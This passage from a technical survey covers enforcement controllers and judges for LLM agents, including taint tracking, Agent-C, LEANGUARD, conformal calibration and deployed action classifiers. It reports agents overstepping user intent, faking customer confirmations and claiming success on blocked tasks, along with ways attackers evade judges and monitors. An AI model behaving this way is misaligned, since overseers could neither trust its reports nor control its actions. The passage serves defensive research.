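Ray proves that the question is in PSPACE for a wider class of rules with the same restrictions on counters. Besides daily caps, this class includes limits on the number of calls, requirements to authenticate before access, and a ban on the assistant sending anything after the user revokes its access. The question can become undecidable again if tests can compare counters with each other, as in "never spend more on travel than on equipment", even if no counter ever goes down.

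### Rules about information

Schneider explains that whether information flows depends on what would have happened in other possible runs, so "No email reveals anything about the contract" is not a property of single runs. Suppose the assistant reads the contract and then writes to Lee, "Let's meet on Tuesday." If it would have written the same email whatever the contract contained, Lee learns nothing about the contract. But if it would have proposed Thursday for any contract under 50,000 euros, anyone who knows this habit can infer from "Tuesday" that the contract is worth at least 50,000 euros. The run is the same in both cases, so no test of that run can tell them apart.

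Blocking can even create a flow of information. Suppose the assistant chooses between Tuesday and Thursday by tossing a coin, so its choice reveals nothing. If a controller blocks proposals for Thursday whenever the contract is worth at least 50,000 euros, an email that proposes Thursday reveals that the contract is worth less. The controller creates this flow just by removing some runs, whereas removing runs can never break a safety property.

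Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that implies the absence of the flow. Rule 1 is such a rule, since it stops the assistant from sending anything outside after its first confidential read. Before that read, neither what the assistant sends nor its decision to read a confidential file can depend on the contents of those files. Outsiders therefore receive the same emails whatever the files contain, provided the controller correctly recognises every confidential read and every way of sending something out.

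A state such as Exposed is often called a taint state. It records that the model has had contact with certain data, and the controller then treats everything the model does afterwards as possibly influenced by that data. As a result, the controller also blocks harmless emails, such as the one to Lee about lunch. No general test of the email's text would solve this, because the same sentence, such as "Let's meet on Tuesday", can be harmless or revealing.

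More taint states can reduce the loss. If the company has five kinds of confidential data, the controller needs at most 2^5 = 32 states to record which kinds the assistant has read. It can then let the assistant write to the auditors after reading the accounts but not after reading personnel files. The company can also start a new session for unrelated work. The controller may return to Clean if the new session has no access to the old context or to notes the assistant made from it.

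Taint states can also protect the company from instructions hidden in outside text. After the assistant has read a web page or an email from a stranger, a controller could block all transfers, so the text can't cause a payment. But then the assistant couldn't pay an invoice that arrived by email, even if the employee asked it to.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, permits some of this work by tracking individual values instead of marking the whole session. Ray classifies it as a system that relies on separating control from data. A model that sees only the user's request writes a program of tool calls. Another model, which can't call tools, extracts values such as names and amounts from documents. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks this against the rules before it executes a call. For the invoice, the employee's request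 determines that a transfer will happen, and the document supplies only the amount, if the company's rules permit that. The assistant could also send an email about lunch after reading the contract, as long as nothing in the email depended on the contract.

The system still has to label values conservatively. A meeting day that the second model extracts from the contract counts as confidential even if the client already knows it. If the program sends Lee a standard message only when the price is above 50,000 euros, the message reveals something about the price even though its text never changes, so a sound system has to block it too.

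Separating control from data also rules out tasks in which a document must determine the next step. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to work through a to-do list a colleague emailed. A program written before anyone opens the email can't contain the tasks on that list. If the system lets the list add new tool calls, an attacker who can edit the list can add them too.

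## Putting the controller around a live agent

The previous section assumed that the controller has correct facts whenever the model proposes a call. With a live agent, software has to fetch those facts, and the agent still has work to do after the controller refuses a call.

### One enforcement step

Suppose the office assistant has already paid Lee 300 euros today, and the model proposes a transfer of another 150. The software goes through five steps:

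1. It parses the model's text into a tool name and arguments, and rejects the call if the tool doesn't exist or the amount isn't a number.
2. It fetches the facts the rule needs: the date from a trusted clock and Lee's total for that date from the controller's counter.
3. It tests the rule. Since 300 + 150 is within Rule 2's cap of 500, the transfer is allowed.
4. It records the transfer, which raises Lee's total to 450, and sends it to the bank.
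5. It updates the record when the bank reports the outcome.

The total has to go up before the software contacts the bank. Otherwise, if the connection drops after the bank has made the payment, the total stays at 300. The model gets an error and retries, the controller allows the transfer again, and Lee receives 600 euros. *LEANGUARD* records a reservation before it executes an approved call, and later marks the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. A call with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation, including any quota it used. The controller would then refuse the second transfer to Lee, although if the first one never arrived, Lee may have to wait for money the cap permits.

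Facts can also change between the lookup and the execution. *LEANGUARD* therefore attaches a revision number to each snapshot of the company's records and ties a user's confirmation to that number, so the confirmation doesn't carry over if the records change.

A missing fact can also let a call through, as the section on action classes explained. *LEANGUARD* therefore distinguishes an error from "false". It allows a call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation ran without errors.

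### Facts and transitions that the model must not supply

The Salesforce refund agent from the opening section accepted a customer's claim that an email address was verified. A controller can fail in the same way if it gets its facts from the model. If `send_email` had a `contains_confidential` field, a model misled by a document could fill in "no", and the controller would then apply Rule 1 correctly to a false statement.

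Like the software of Yu and colleagues, *LEANGUARD* ignores the model's claims that a user has approved something. It also ignores such claims in a tool's output. A confirmation counts only if it matches the exact action, its arguments and the details the customer saw, and it can be used only once. Approval for one exchange therefore can't authorise a different one.

Letting the model declare a transition is just as risky. Suppose the company adds a tool `start_new_task()` that returns the controller from Exposed to Clean. The model could call it while the contract was still in its context, either because the confidential work appeared finished or because a web page contained an instruction to call it. Transitions should depend on events that the software detects directly, such as a tool's result or the creation of a new session without the old context.

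### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that checks rules while the model is producing a tool call. Its rule language has five basic predicates. `Before` says that a call needs an earlier one, `After` that it needs a later one, and `Seq` that two calls occur in a given order. `Forall` puts a condition on every use of a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one use. Here is one of their examples:

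Before(read(file = f₁), True, open(file = f₂), f₁ = f₂)

This means the agent may read a file only if it has already opened it. The entry "True" means the rule covers all reads. Rule 1 would be a negated `Seq`, which forbids any outside email after a confidential read.

Rules can also use functions, written by the tools' developers, that read the tools' data. One such function checks whether a proposed refund goes to the payment method used for the order. Rule 2 could use a function that returns how much a recipient has received today, so the payment system, not the controller, would keep the running totals.

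After the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. It passes the formula to Z3, a program that determines whether some assignment of values makes a formula true. Z3 checks whether the run, including the new call, could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules, which is the previous section's test for a good history. Agent-C accepts the call only if Z3 confirms this, so if Z3 reaches its two-minute limit, the agent loses the call but breaks no rule.

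Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C accepts. The guarantee is weaker for `After` rules, which require something to happen later. If the agent tries to finish without closing a file it had to close, Agent-C can only end the session with an error.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can backtrack through the model's output, discarding a single argument if its type is wrong, or everything back to the tool's name if the call would break a rule. Backtracking requires token probabilities that providers of closed models don't fully share, so with those models Agent-C waits for a complete call and prompts the model again if the call fails. With Qwen3-8B, the agent followed the rules in every run under both methods. It completed 42.1% of retail tasks with backtracking, compared with 36.5% with reprompting, and produced 40%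 fewer output tokens.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a written company policy. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 tasks in each domain in which the user tries to get something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Over all tasks, it rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility, the share of tasks completed within the policy, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6%. The results on ordinary tasks alone were:

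| Model and domain | Conformance, without → with Agent-C | Utility, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The gains in utility were modest, at less than one task in fifty for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks. A task counts as failed if the agent completed it by breaking the policy, so blocking the violation does not lower utility and gives the agent another chance to succeed. The effect on the adversarial tasks was larger. In retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

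Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other systems on three open-weight Qwen3 models. AgentSpec is a language for rules made of a trigger, a condition and a response, but its rules can't refer to data held by the tools. DynaGuard is a judge, a language model that reads the policy in English and decides whether each call complies. Average conformance was 37.8% with no guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. On ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, utility was 25.5% with no guard, 9.6% with DynaGuard, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C.

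DynaGuard prevented much useful work and still missed violations. In one case it let the agent disclose order details to a customer who had not yet proved her identity. AgentSpec did much better, and on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B its utility was slightly higher than Agent-C's (38.7% against 35.8%). Kamath and colleagues encoded the policies for AgentSpec themselves, so a specialist in that language might get better results. They did not test DynaGuard or AgentSpec with the closed models.

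The 100% figure means that the agent always followed the rules as someone had encoded them. If the proof and the software are correct, the result has to be 100%, whether or not the rules match what the company wants. For example, the retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The encoded condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so on its own it would also accept a card that doesn't belong to the customer, although the refund tool may reject such a card.

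The customer's approval has a similar weakness, because Agent-C records it through a tool, `action_confirmed`, that the model itself calls. If the model calls it without asking the customer, the formal record shows an approval that never happened, and the next step can pass.

Agent-C also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard and 409 with AgentSpec.

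### Proving that the checker is correct

*LEANGUARD* applies formal proof to the checking program itself. Its policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. A rule can test the current data and three kinds of condition on the past: that something held at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that it has held continuously since some event. Rule 1 needs only the second kind, since it forbids an outside email if a confidential read has happened at least once.

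The policy language has a mathematical definition, separate from the program that evaluates policies. The central proof shows that, for every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the definition does. Lean checks this proof when someone builds the policy, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a proof at every call.

The proof assumes that the software reads the company's records correctly, that every consequential call passes through the checker, and that the formal rules match the policy people wrote in English. For the experiments on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a language model drafted 45 rules for 43 tools, and people corrected them. The proof also doesn't cover how a conversation is converted into a record of the customer's consent. In the experiments, another model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced a confirmation it should not have.

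The tests used 278 τ²-bench tasks and five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that changed data in ways the formal policy forbids. With *LEANGUARD*, they executed none, and the system stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs. Stopping most of these calls probably prevented no harm. Many were repeated attempts, and 551 were invalid, mostly because the agent tried to use tools that belonged to the customer's phone.

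A language-model judge also checked the runs against the full English policy. It found violations in 9.7% of runs without a guard and in 6.5% of runs with *LEANGUARD* when the agent received an explanation for each refusal. Every call in the guarded runs had satisfied the formal rules. An audit traced the remaining findings to mistakes by the judge and to two causes that the proof can't remove: requirements that nobody had formalised and false confirmations.

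Another benchmark, DTap, tests attacks that use malicious instructions. With the controller, the success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% when the attacker gave the instructions directly, and from 22.3% to 3.8% when they were hidden in material the agent read. But completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agent had no permission to change any data in the test. The telecom tasks are a fairer test, since they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while completion of ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%.

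### After a refusal

A sound controller remains sound whatever the agent does after a refusal, as long as the controller checks every new call. The agent's response to a refusal then mainly affects how much work gets done. If a fallible judge makes the decisions, the response also affects safety, because each new attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

The simplest response is to stop the whole task, but this prevents useful actions too. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) criticises LlamaFirewall, a guard that works this way, because it ends a legitimate task as soon as the agent follows a malicious instruction in something it has read. The paper's own system returns the judge's reasons to the agent, which can then go back to the user's request. Under such attacks, this system reduced harmful calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks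 by about 10%. The judge found only 89.5% of the harmful calls in recorded runs from AgentDojo, so the system is not sound.

If the agent may try again, the number of retries needs a limit. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, sets a fixed number of retries and counts the run as a failure if none is approved. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) also tells the agent that it may give up. That option matters for requests that no revision can make acceptable, such as emailing the contract to a client under Rule 1.

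The experiments with *LEANGUARD* show how much an explanation helps. In one set of runs, the agent learned only that the software had not executed its call. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
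| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out correctly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Agents that received an explanation for a refusal repeated themselves less and met the missing requirement more often, but they recovered only 9.1% of the refused actions. Many of the rest should not have been allowed in any form. Compared with no guard, refusals without an explanation significantly reduced task completion, while refusals with an explanation did not. The difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

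Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) found an even smaller benefit in *RAIL Guard*. They ran 400 scenarios with four models, using a judge to check each call. The rate of unsafe executions was 10.6% with no guard, 7.7% when the judge blocked calls, and 7.1% when the agent could also revise its plan. The difference between the last two rates was not significant. Task completion stayed between 70% and 71% in all three conditions, although a caption in the same paper gives it as 34% to 38%. All three researchers work for the company that makes the system.

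A controller can also replace the refused call with a permitted one, such as by cutting a transfer of 200 euros to the 100 left under the cap. *LEANGUARD* includes a search that finds such changes and proves that the policy allows each one. The search ran on recorded refusals after the experiments, so no agent used its results. Only 252 of 1,613 refusals were due to argument values, and the search found a permitted change for 88 of them, usually within milliseconds. Most of the others needed an earlier step or the customer's consent, or should not have happened at all.

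Such a replacement is as safe as any other permitted call, but it may not be what the user wants. A supplier who is owed 200 euros may not accept half, and an employee who doesn't know about the change may believe the bill is paid. In 64 of the 88 cases, the search redirected a refund to the original payment method, which seems reasonable for the shop but is what some customers were trying to avoid. Offering users the change seems better than making it without telling them.

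The last option is to hand over to a person. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that acts only when its estimated confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise a human operator takes the step, and the system continues from the resulting screen. A person can complete tasks that the agent can't, but this takes time, and whether the rule is followed then depends on that person's decisions. The controller also needs a record of what the person did. If an employee pays Lee 200 euros by hand and the counter doesn't include it, the assistant may later exceed the cap without the controller detecting it.

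### Whether enforcement changes what the model attempts

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether a controller makes models attempt fewer forbidden calls. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for handling sensitive data in fields such as finance and law. They then used prompts designed to make the models misuse the tools. In some runs nothing intervened, and in others a controller blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results.

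The controller reduced leaks of personal data in all six models. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs with a leak fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. But the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call didn't change detectably. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement is "a catch layer, not a behavioral modifier". They add that their samples could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points or more.

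This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model had no information about the controller until it received a refusal, and by then the run already counted as one with a forbidden attempt. The experiment could therefore hardly have found a deterrent effect. It does show that a controller doesn't change the model's initial inclination, so the company can't assume that the same model would behave well with the controller switched off. The next section takes up the separate statistical question of whether refusals make further attempts less likely within a run.

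The system prompt had a much clearer effect. Instructions to check whether each action was authorised raised the share of runs without a forbidden attempt from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such instructions are a useful addition to a controller because they leave it fewer forbidden attempts to catch.

A model may also rely on controls that it only assumes exist. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a manipulation attempt in its reasoning but still requested four secret credentials, leaving the decision to the tools' access controls. A controller blocked the requests, but without one the model would have received the credentials. Cartagena and Teixeira also saw some models report success on tasks that the controller had blocked. The assistant could therefore tell an employee that it has paid Lee when it hasn't, unless the software reports refusals to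 the employee directly.

### Do capable models still need fixed workflows?

The controllers described so far block individual calls and otherwise let the model choose what to do next. A workflow also prescribes the next step, and people disagree about whether this still helps. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) makes the usual case for workflows. When the stages of a task are known in advance, fixing them makes results less variable, errors easier to find and costs easier to control. Mui would fix only the steps with a right answer, such as whether a customer is verified, and let the model decide how to ask for an order number. Mui also warns that a completely fixed decision tree fails when a customer says something its designers didn't expect.

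Two 2026 studies compared both kinds of agent on the same tasks with the same models and reached opposite conclusions. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) ran 703 customer-service conversations about loans, online shopping and telecoms. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. The other followed it one step at a time, while software chose the next step based on the tools' results and offered only the tools for that step. A conversation scored zero if the agent left out a tool call, added one or changed the order. With GPT-4o, the agent with the whole procedure in its prompt scored 0.564 on average, and the step-by-step agent scored 0.717.

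When nothing went wrong, GPT-4o scored about the same with both (0.871 and 0.873). The workflow's advantage came from conversations in which a tool failed or the customer didn't provide some information. When a tool failed, the agent with only a prompt often carried on and scored 0.511, while the agent with the workflow stopped correctly and scored 0.857. Balaji and colleagues work for a company that uses this kind of workflow in its products, and all four models they tested date from 2024.

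*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare a prompt containing the full procedure with a workflow built in LangGraph, a widely used framework. Each method handled 200 conversations per procedure. The workflow failed in 24% of conversations about travel booking, 9% about technical support and 17% about insurance claims, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% for the prompt. The workflow sometimes repeated questions, skipped phases or got stuck in loops. GPT-4.1, a judge model from another company, also rated the prompt better on 11 of 15 measures and the workflow better on none.

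However, Dennis and colleagues tested a weak form of control. At each branch, a separate call to the language model chose the transition, whereas the system of Balaji and colleagues used fixed conditions on the tools' results. The judges in the newer study rated the quality of conversations, including how natural they sounded and whether the agent reached the end of the procedure, but did not count violations. An agent could therefore score well even if it issued a refund before checking the customer's identity.

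The Agent-C experiments fill part of this gap, since they used the same Claude model. With the company's policy in its prompt and no controller, the model broke the policy in 7% of ordinary retail tasks and 30% of ordinary airline tasks. Adding Agent-C removed the violations of the encoded rules without prescribing the order of the conversation, and utility rose slightly. For refunds and identity checks, the evidence favours giving a capable model the whole procedure and enforcing only the order of steps that matters. A rule that no refund may come before a successful identity check needs only two states, and the agent can still ask about the purchase, the reason and the payment method in whatever sequence suits the customer.

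## When classifying an action takes judgement

If the company relaxes Rule 1 to forbid only outside emails that contain confidential information, the controller keeps its two states. But in Exposed, its decision on an email to Lee depends on what the text means, which no exact test can determine. Predicates such as "this message contains personal data" and "the user authorised this" have the same problem. To evaluate any of these, the controller needs a judge, a fallible classifier that is often a language model itself.

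The machine remains deterministic, since the same state and the same answer from the judge always produce the same verdict. But the judge's answer may be wrong, so the company can no longer guarantee that no run breaks the rule, and can at most guarantee a low probability of a violation.

A judge can err in two ways. The miss rate β is the share of violations that it lets through, and the false-block rate α is the share of harmless calls that it blocks. An overall accuracy figure can hide both rates. If 2 emails in 100 contain confidential information, a judge that approves every email is right 98% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

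A miss does more damage when it leaves the controller in the wrong state. If the judge misses a leak in one email, that email goes out. If the company also uses the judge to decide which unlabelled documents are confidential, and it misses the contract, the controller stays in Clean and allows every later email without calling the judge again. A company that can label its documents should therefore use the labels instead of the judge to evaluate predicates that change the state.

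### Trading misses for false blocks

Most judges can score how likely a call is to be a violation, and the controller blocks the call if the score s is at least some threshold θ. Lowering θ catches more violations but also blocks more harmless calls.

Ray illustrates this with a simulated judge. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for harmless calls and around 2.5 for violations. The distributions overlap, so no threshold fully separates them. A threshold that misses 5% of violations blocks about 20% of harmless calls. Reducing the misses to 1% raises the false blocks to 43%, and reducing them to 0.1% raises them to 72%.

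The frontier is the curve showing the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve at each miss rate with the available information. Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that the best rule calculates how many times more probable the information would be if the call were a violation than if it were harmless, and blocks the call when this ratio is above a cut-off. Ray concludes that a controller cannot beat the frontier with a cleverer rule or a combination of judges that uses the same information.

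More information can reduce both harm and the blocking of harmless actions, sometimes by a lot. When the approving model in the experiment by Wu and colleagues read only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 52.0% of their harmless counterparts. When it also read the report of observed effects, these figures fell to 1.0% and zero.

But a judge has to be able to use the extra information. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical calls and text. In one case of each pair, the instruction behind the call came from the user. In the other, it came from a tool's output, which doesn't count as authorisation. A judge that reads only the call can't tell the two apart. When also given the context, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs, and one with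 half a billion never did. The test covers only where an instruction came from, which is one part of judging whether the user authorised an action.

### From one call to a whole run

A miss rate that looks low for a single call can be high for a long run. Suppose each step is a violation with probability q, the judge misses a violation with probability β, and the steps are independent. Any given step then contains a missed violation with probability qβ, and a run of H steps contains none with probability (1 − qβ)^H. Therefore

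P(at least one missed violation) = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If 2% of steps are violations and the judge misses 5% of them, qβ is 0.001, and the chance that at least one violation gets through in a 200-step run is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Cutting the miss rate to 1% would reduce this to about 4%, but with the simulated judge, the controller would then block about 84 of the run's 196 harmless calls instead of 38.

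The frequency of violations matters as much as the miss rate. If only one step in 10,000 is a violation, the same judge lets a violation through in about 0.1% of runs. If an attacker has taken over the model and every proposal is a violation, the chance that at least one gets through exceeds 50% after 14 steps.

Steps in a real run are rarely independent, because a judge that misses one leak may well miss others like it. If q and β stay the same at every step, dependence can make the 18% as low as 0.1%, when all the misses fall in the same few runs, or as high as 20%, when no run has more than one miss.

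### A guarantee from a limited number of examples

The company has to estimate its judge's miss rate from examples. Ray adapts conformal risk control, which guarantees a limit on misses without assuming how the scores are distributed. The company collects n calls that people have labelled as violations and scores them with the judge. To keep the miss rate at or below τ, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down.

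With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, k is 5. The judge misses a new violation only if the violation scores below the fifth-lowest of the 99. If the new violation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 100.

The guarantee assumes that the violations in the sample and those the controller will meet are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. A new model, a new kind of task or an attacker who looks for the judge's blind spots can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the company might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more violations than it should.

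To cover a whole run, Ray sets τ = δ/H, where δ is the acceptable chance that the run contains a missed violation. The chances at each step then add up to at most δ, even if the steps depend on each other.

As with soundness, a controller can satisfy this certificate by blocking everything. If there are so few examples that (n + 1)τ is less than 1, then k is zero, no score can serve as the threshold, and the controller blocks every call that depends on the judge. For a run of 200 steps and a δ of 5%, τ is 0.025%, so the company needs at least 3,999 labelled violations to avoid this.

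A finite-state controller can reduce that number, because H has to count only the calls that go to the judge. If the controller split Exposed into several states to count the outside emails the assistant proposes there, it could send the first five to the judge and refuse the rest outright. H would then be 5, and 99 labelled violations would be enough to set a threshold. Ray also shows that calibrating on whole recorded runs removes the division by H, but the recorded runs then have to be exchangeable with future ones.

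Ray tried the method with 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. The judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden attacks from earlier sections. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, set the thresholds on one half and tested them on the other.

At a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything because the sample was too small, regardless of the judges' quality. Half of the 35 violations is at most 18, and 19 × 0.05 is less than 1. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B, an open model used as the reference, missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78.0% of harmless items. With so few examples, k was 1, so a single violation with an unusually low score could lower the threshold. At 20%, Gemma missed 13.8%, but the margin of error extended to 26.4%, so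 the data can't confirm that it met the target.

The items in this test were instruction strings, not full tool calls with arguments and a history, so the figures don't show how the same judges would perform inside a controller. On 60 labelled tool calls that Ray compiled separately, the 7-billion Qwen model did far better at the 10% target, with 6.4% misses and 3% false blocks. The 3-billion model met the target only with a false-block rate of 58%, and the smallest only by blocking everything. Sixty calls are too few to settle much, but they do show that the false-block rate needed to meet a target depends strongly on the judge and the items. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier already in commercial use, missed 15% of the violations in these tool calls and 46% of those in the AgentDojo instructions, with false-block rates of about 10% on both.

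An attacker can alter text that the judge reads so as to raise its miss rate. If such changes add at most η to the miss rate at each step, Ray proves that the limit on the chance of a missed violation rises from δ to

min(1, δ + Hη)

Over 200 steps, an η of half a percentage point raises the limit to 1, which guarantees nothing. The company could compensate by calibrating to the stricter target δ/H − η if it has verified that η is below δ/H. How to verify this for every possible rewording is an open problem. Rule 2's daily cap is unaffected because adding up payments doesn't involve a judge.

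### What a refusal changes

An offline test scores a fixed list of calls. In a live run, the model reads each refusal and may propose a call it would not otherwise have proposed, so the list depends on the judge's verdicts.

Ray uses two imaginary agents to prove that offline data can't determine how well a judge will perform live. The agents behave identically until a proposal is refused, and the judge gives both the same scores. After a refusal, the first agent makes only a harmless proposal, while the second may attempt another violation. To prevent every violation, a controller must block both agents' first proposals and also the second agent's next one, even though it may be harmless. Runs recorded without a controller contain no refusals, so the company can't use them to tell which kind of agent it has.

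A controller's state can be useful here. In another of Ray's examples, an agent makes a further proposal after a refusal, and the judge always gives this proposal the same score. The proposal is a violation with probability 60% if the refused call had a high score, but only 2% if the refused call had a low one. A controller that stores whether the earlier score was high or low can block the risky retry and allow the other. If at most 5% of runs may be unsafe, the best controller with this memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. The best controller that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and a fixed threshold blocks 1.14. However, finding the best policy requires knowing how the agent responds to refusals, and Ray chose those probabilities for the example.

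Ray also ran a live agent, the 7-billion Qwen model, through 949 AgentDojo episodes with no judge and again with each of two judges:

| Judge | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters, θ = 0.5 | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, θ = 0.7 | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The 3-billion judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked more than three quarters of all calls. The harm to ordinary work is clearest in the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a judge. The judge blocked 85% of calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7-billion judge did little harm to ordinary work, but its effect on attacks across the whole benchmark could be due to chance. Since the thresholds differed as well as the models, the table doesn't show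 that smaller judges are safer. The agent was also weak, completing only a quarter of its tasks even without a judge.

Ray's matched rerun of 389 episodes doesn't show whether refusals make further attempts less likely within a run, which the previous section left open, because it counted successful attacks and not attempts. In the rerun, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge to refusals that diverted the agent into a different attack. Some of them may be noise, because the agent without a judge fell for 45 attacks on these tasks in the original run and 38 in the rerun.

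### Error rates of classifiers in deployed coding agents

AI companies now use far larger models to approve actions in their own products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that checks actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, but most other actions, including shell commands, go through it. The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reasons about any flagged actions.

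On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the slower check, like the language model in CARE, can only release blocked actions, so it adds misses. In 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The 17% is the most realistic of these figures but also the least certain, because nine misses in 52 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

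In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Adding those made it worse at catching overstepping. When given only the tool calls, it missed the least overstepping but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

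Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 55% of runs with 200 checked calls would contain at least one false block if errors were independent. Claude Code therefore lets the agent continue after a refusal, and hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

In OpenAI's Codex, a separate agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample of internal use. After more than half of the reviewer's refusals, Codex found an acceptable way to continue. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overstepping. It also missed 0.7% of actions caused by hidden instructions in the three main categories of attack, and 9.8% when the test also included deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz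 and colleagues say that many of the additional misses were not serious. They also report that testers misled the reviewer, and they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

Here are these rates beside those of Gemma, the reference judge in the offline test:

| Judge | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, calibrated to a 10% target | 1.0% | 78.0% |
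| Claude Code, quick check only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, full process | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex reviewer | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The rows come from different test items, so they can't be used to rank the judges. The 0.9% for Codex is the share of requests refused in a sample that users had approved, and some of those refusals may have been correct. The table does show that the operators made different trade-offs between missing harmful actions and blocking harmless ones. Gemma's threshold had to satisfy a guarantee about misses, and as a result it blocked most harmless work. The companies accepted more misses so that their agents could keep working, and neither offers a certificate.

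Such a classifier may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own projects. The same article reports that Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research found successful attacks, and that its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that this is not the miss rate on real traffic.

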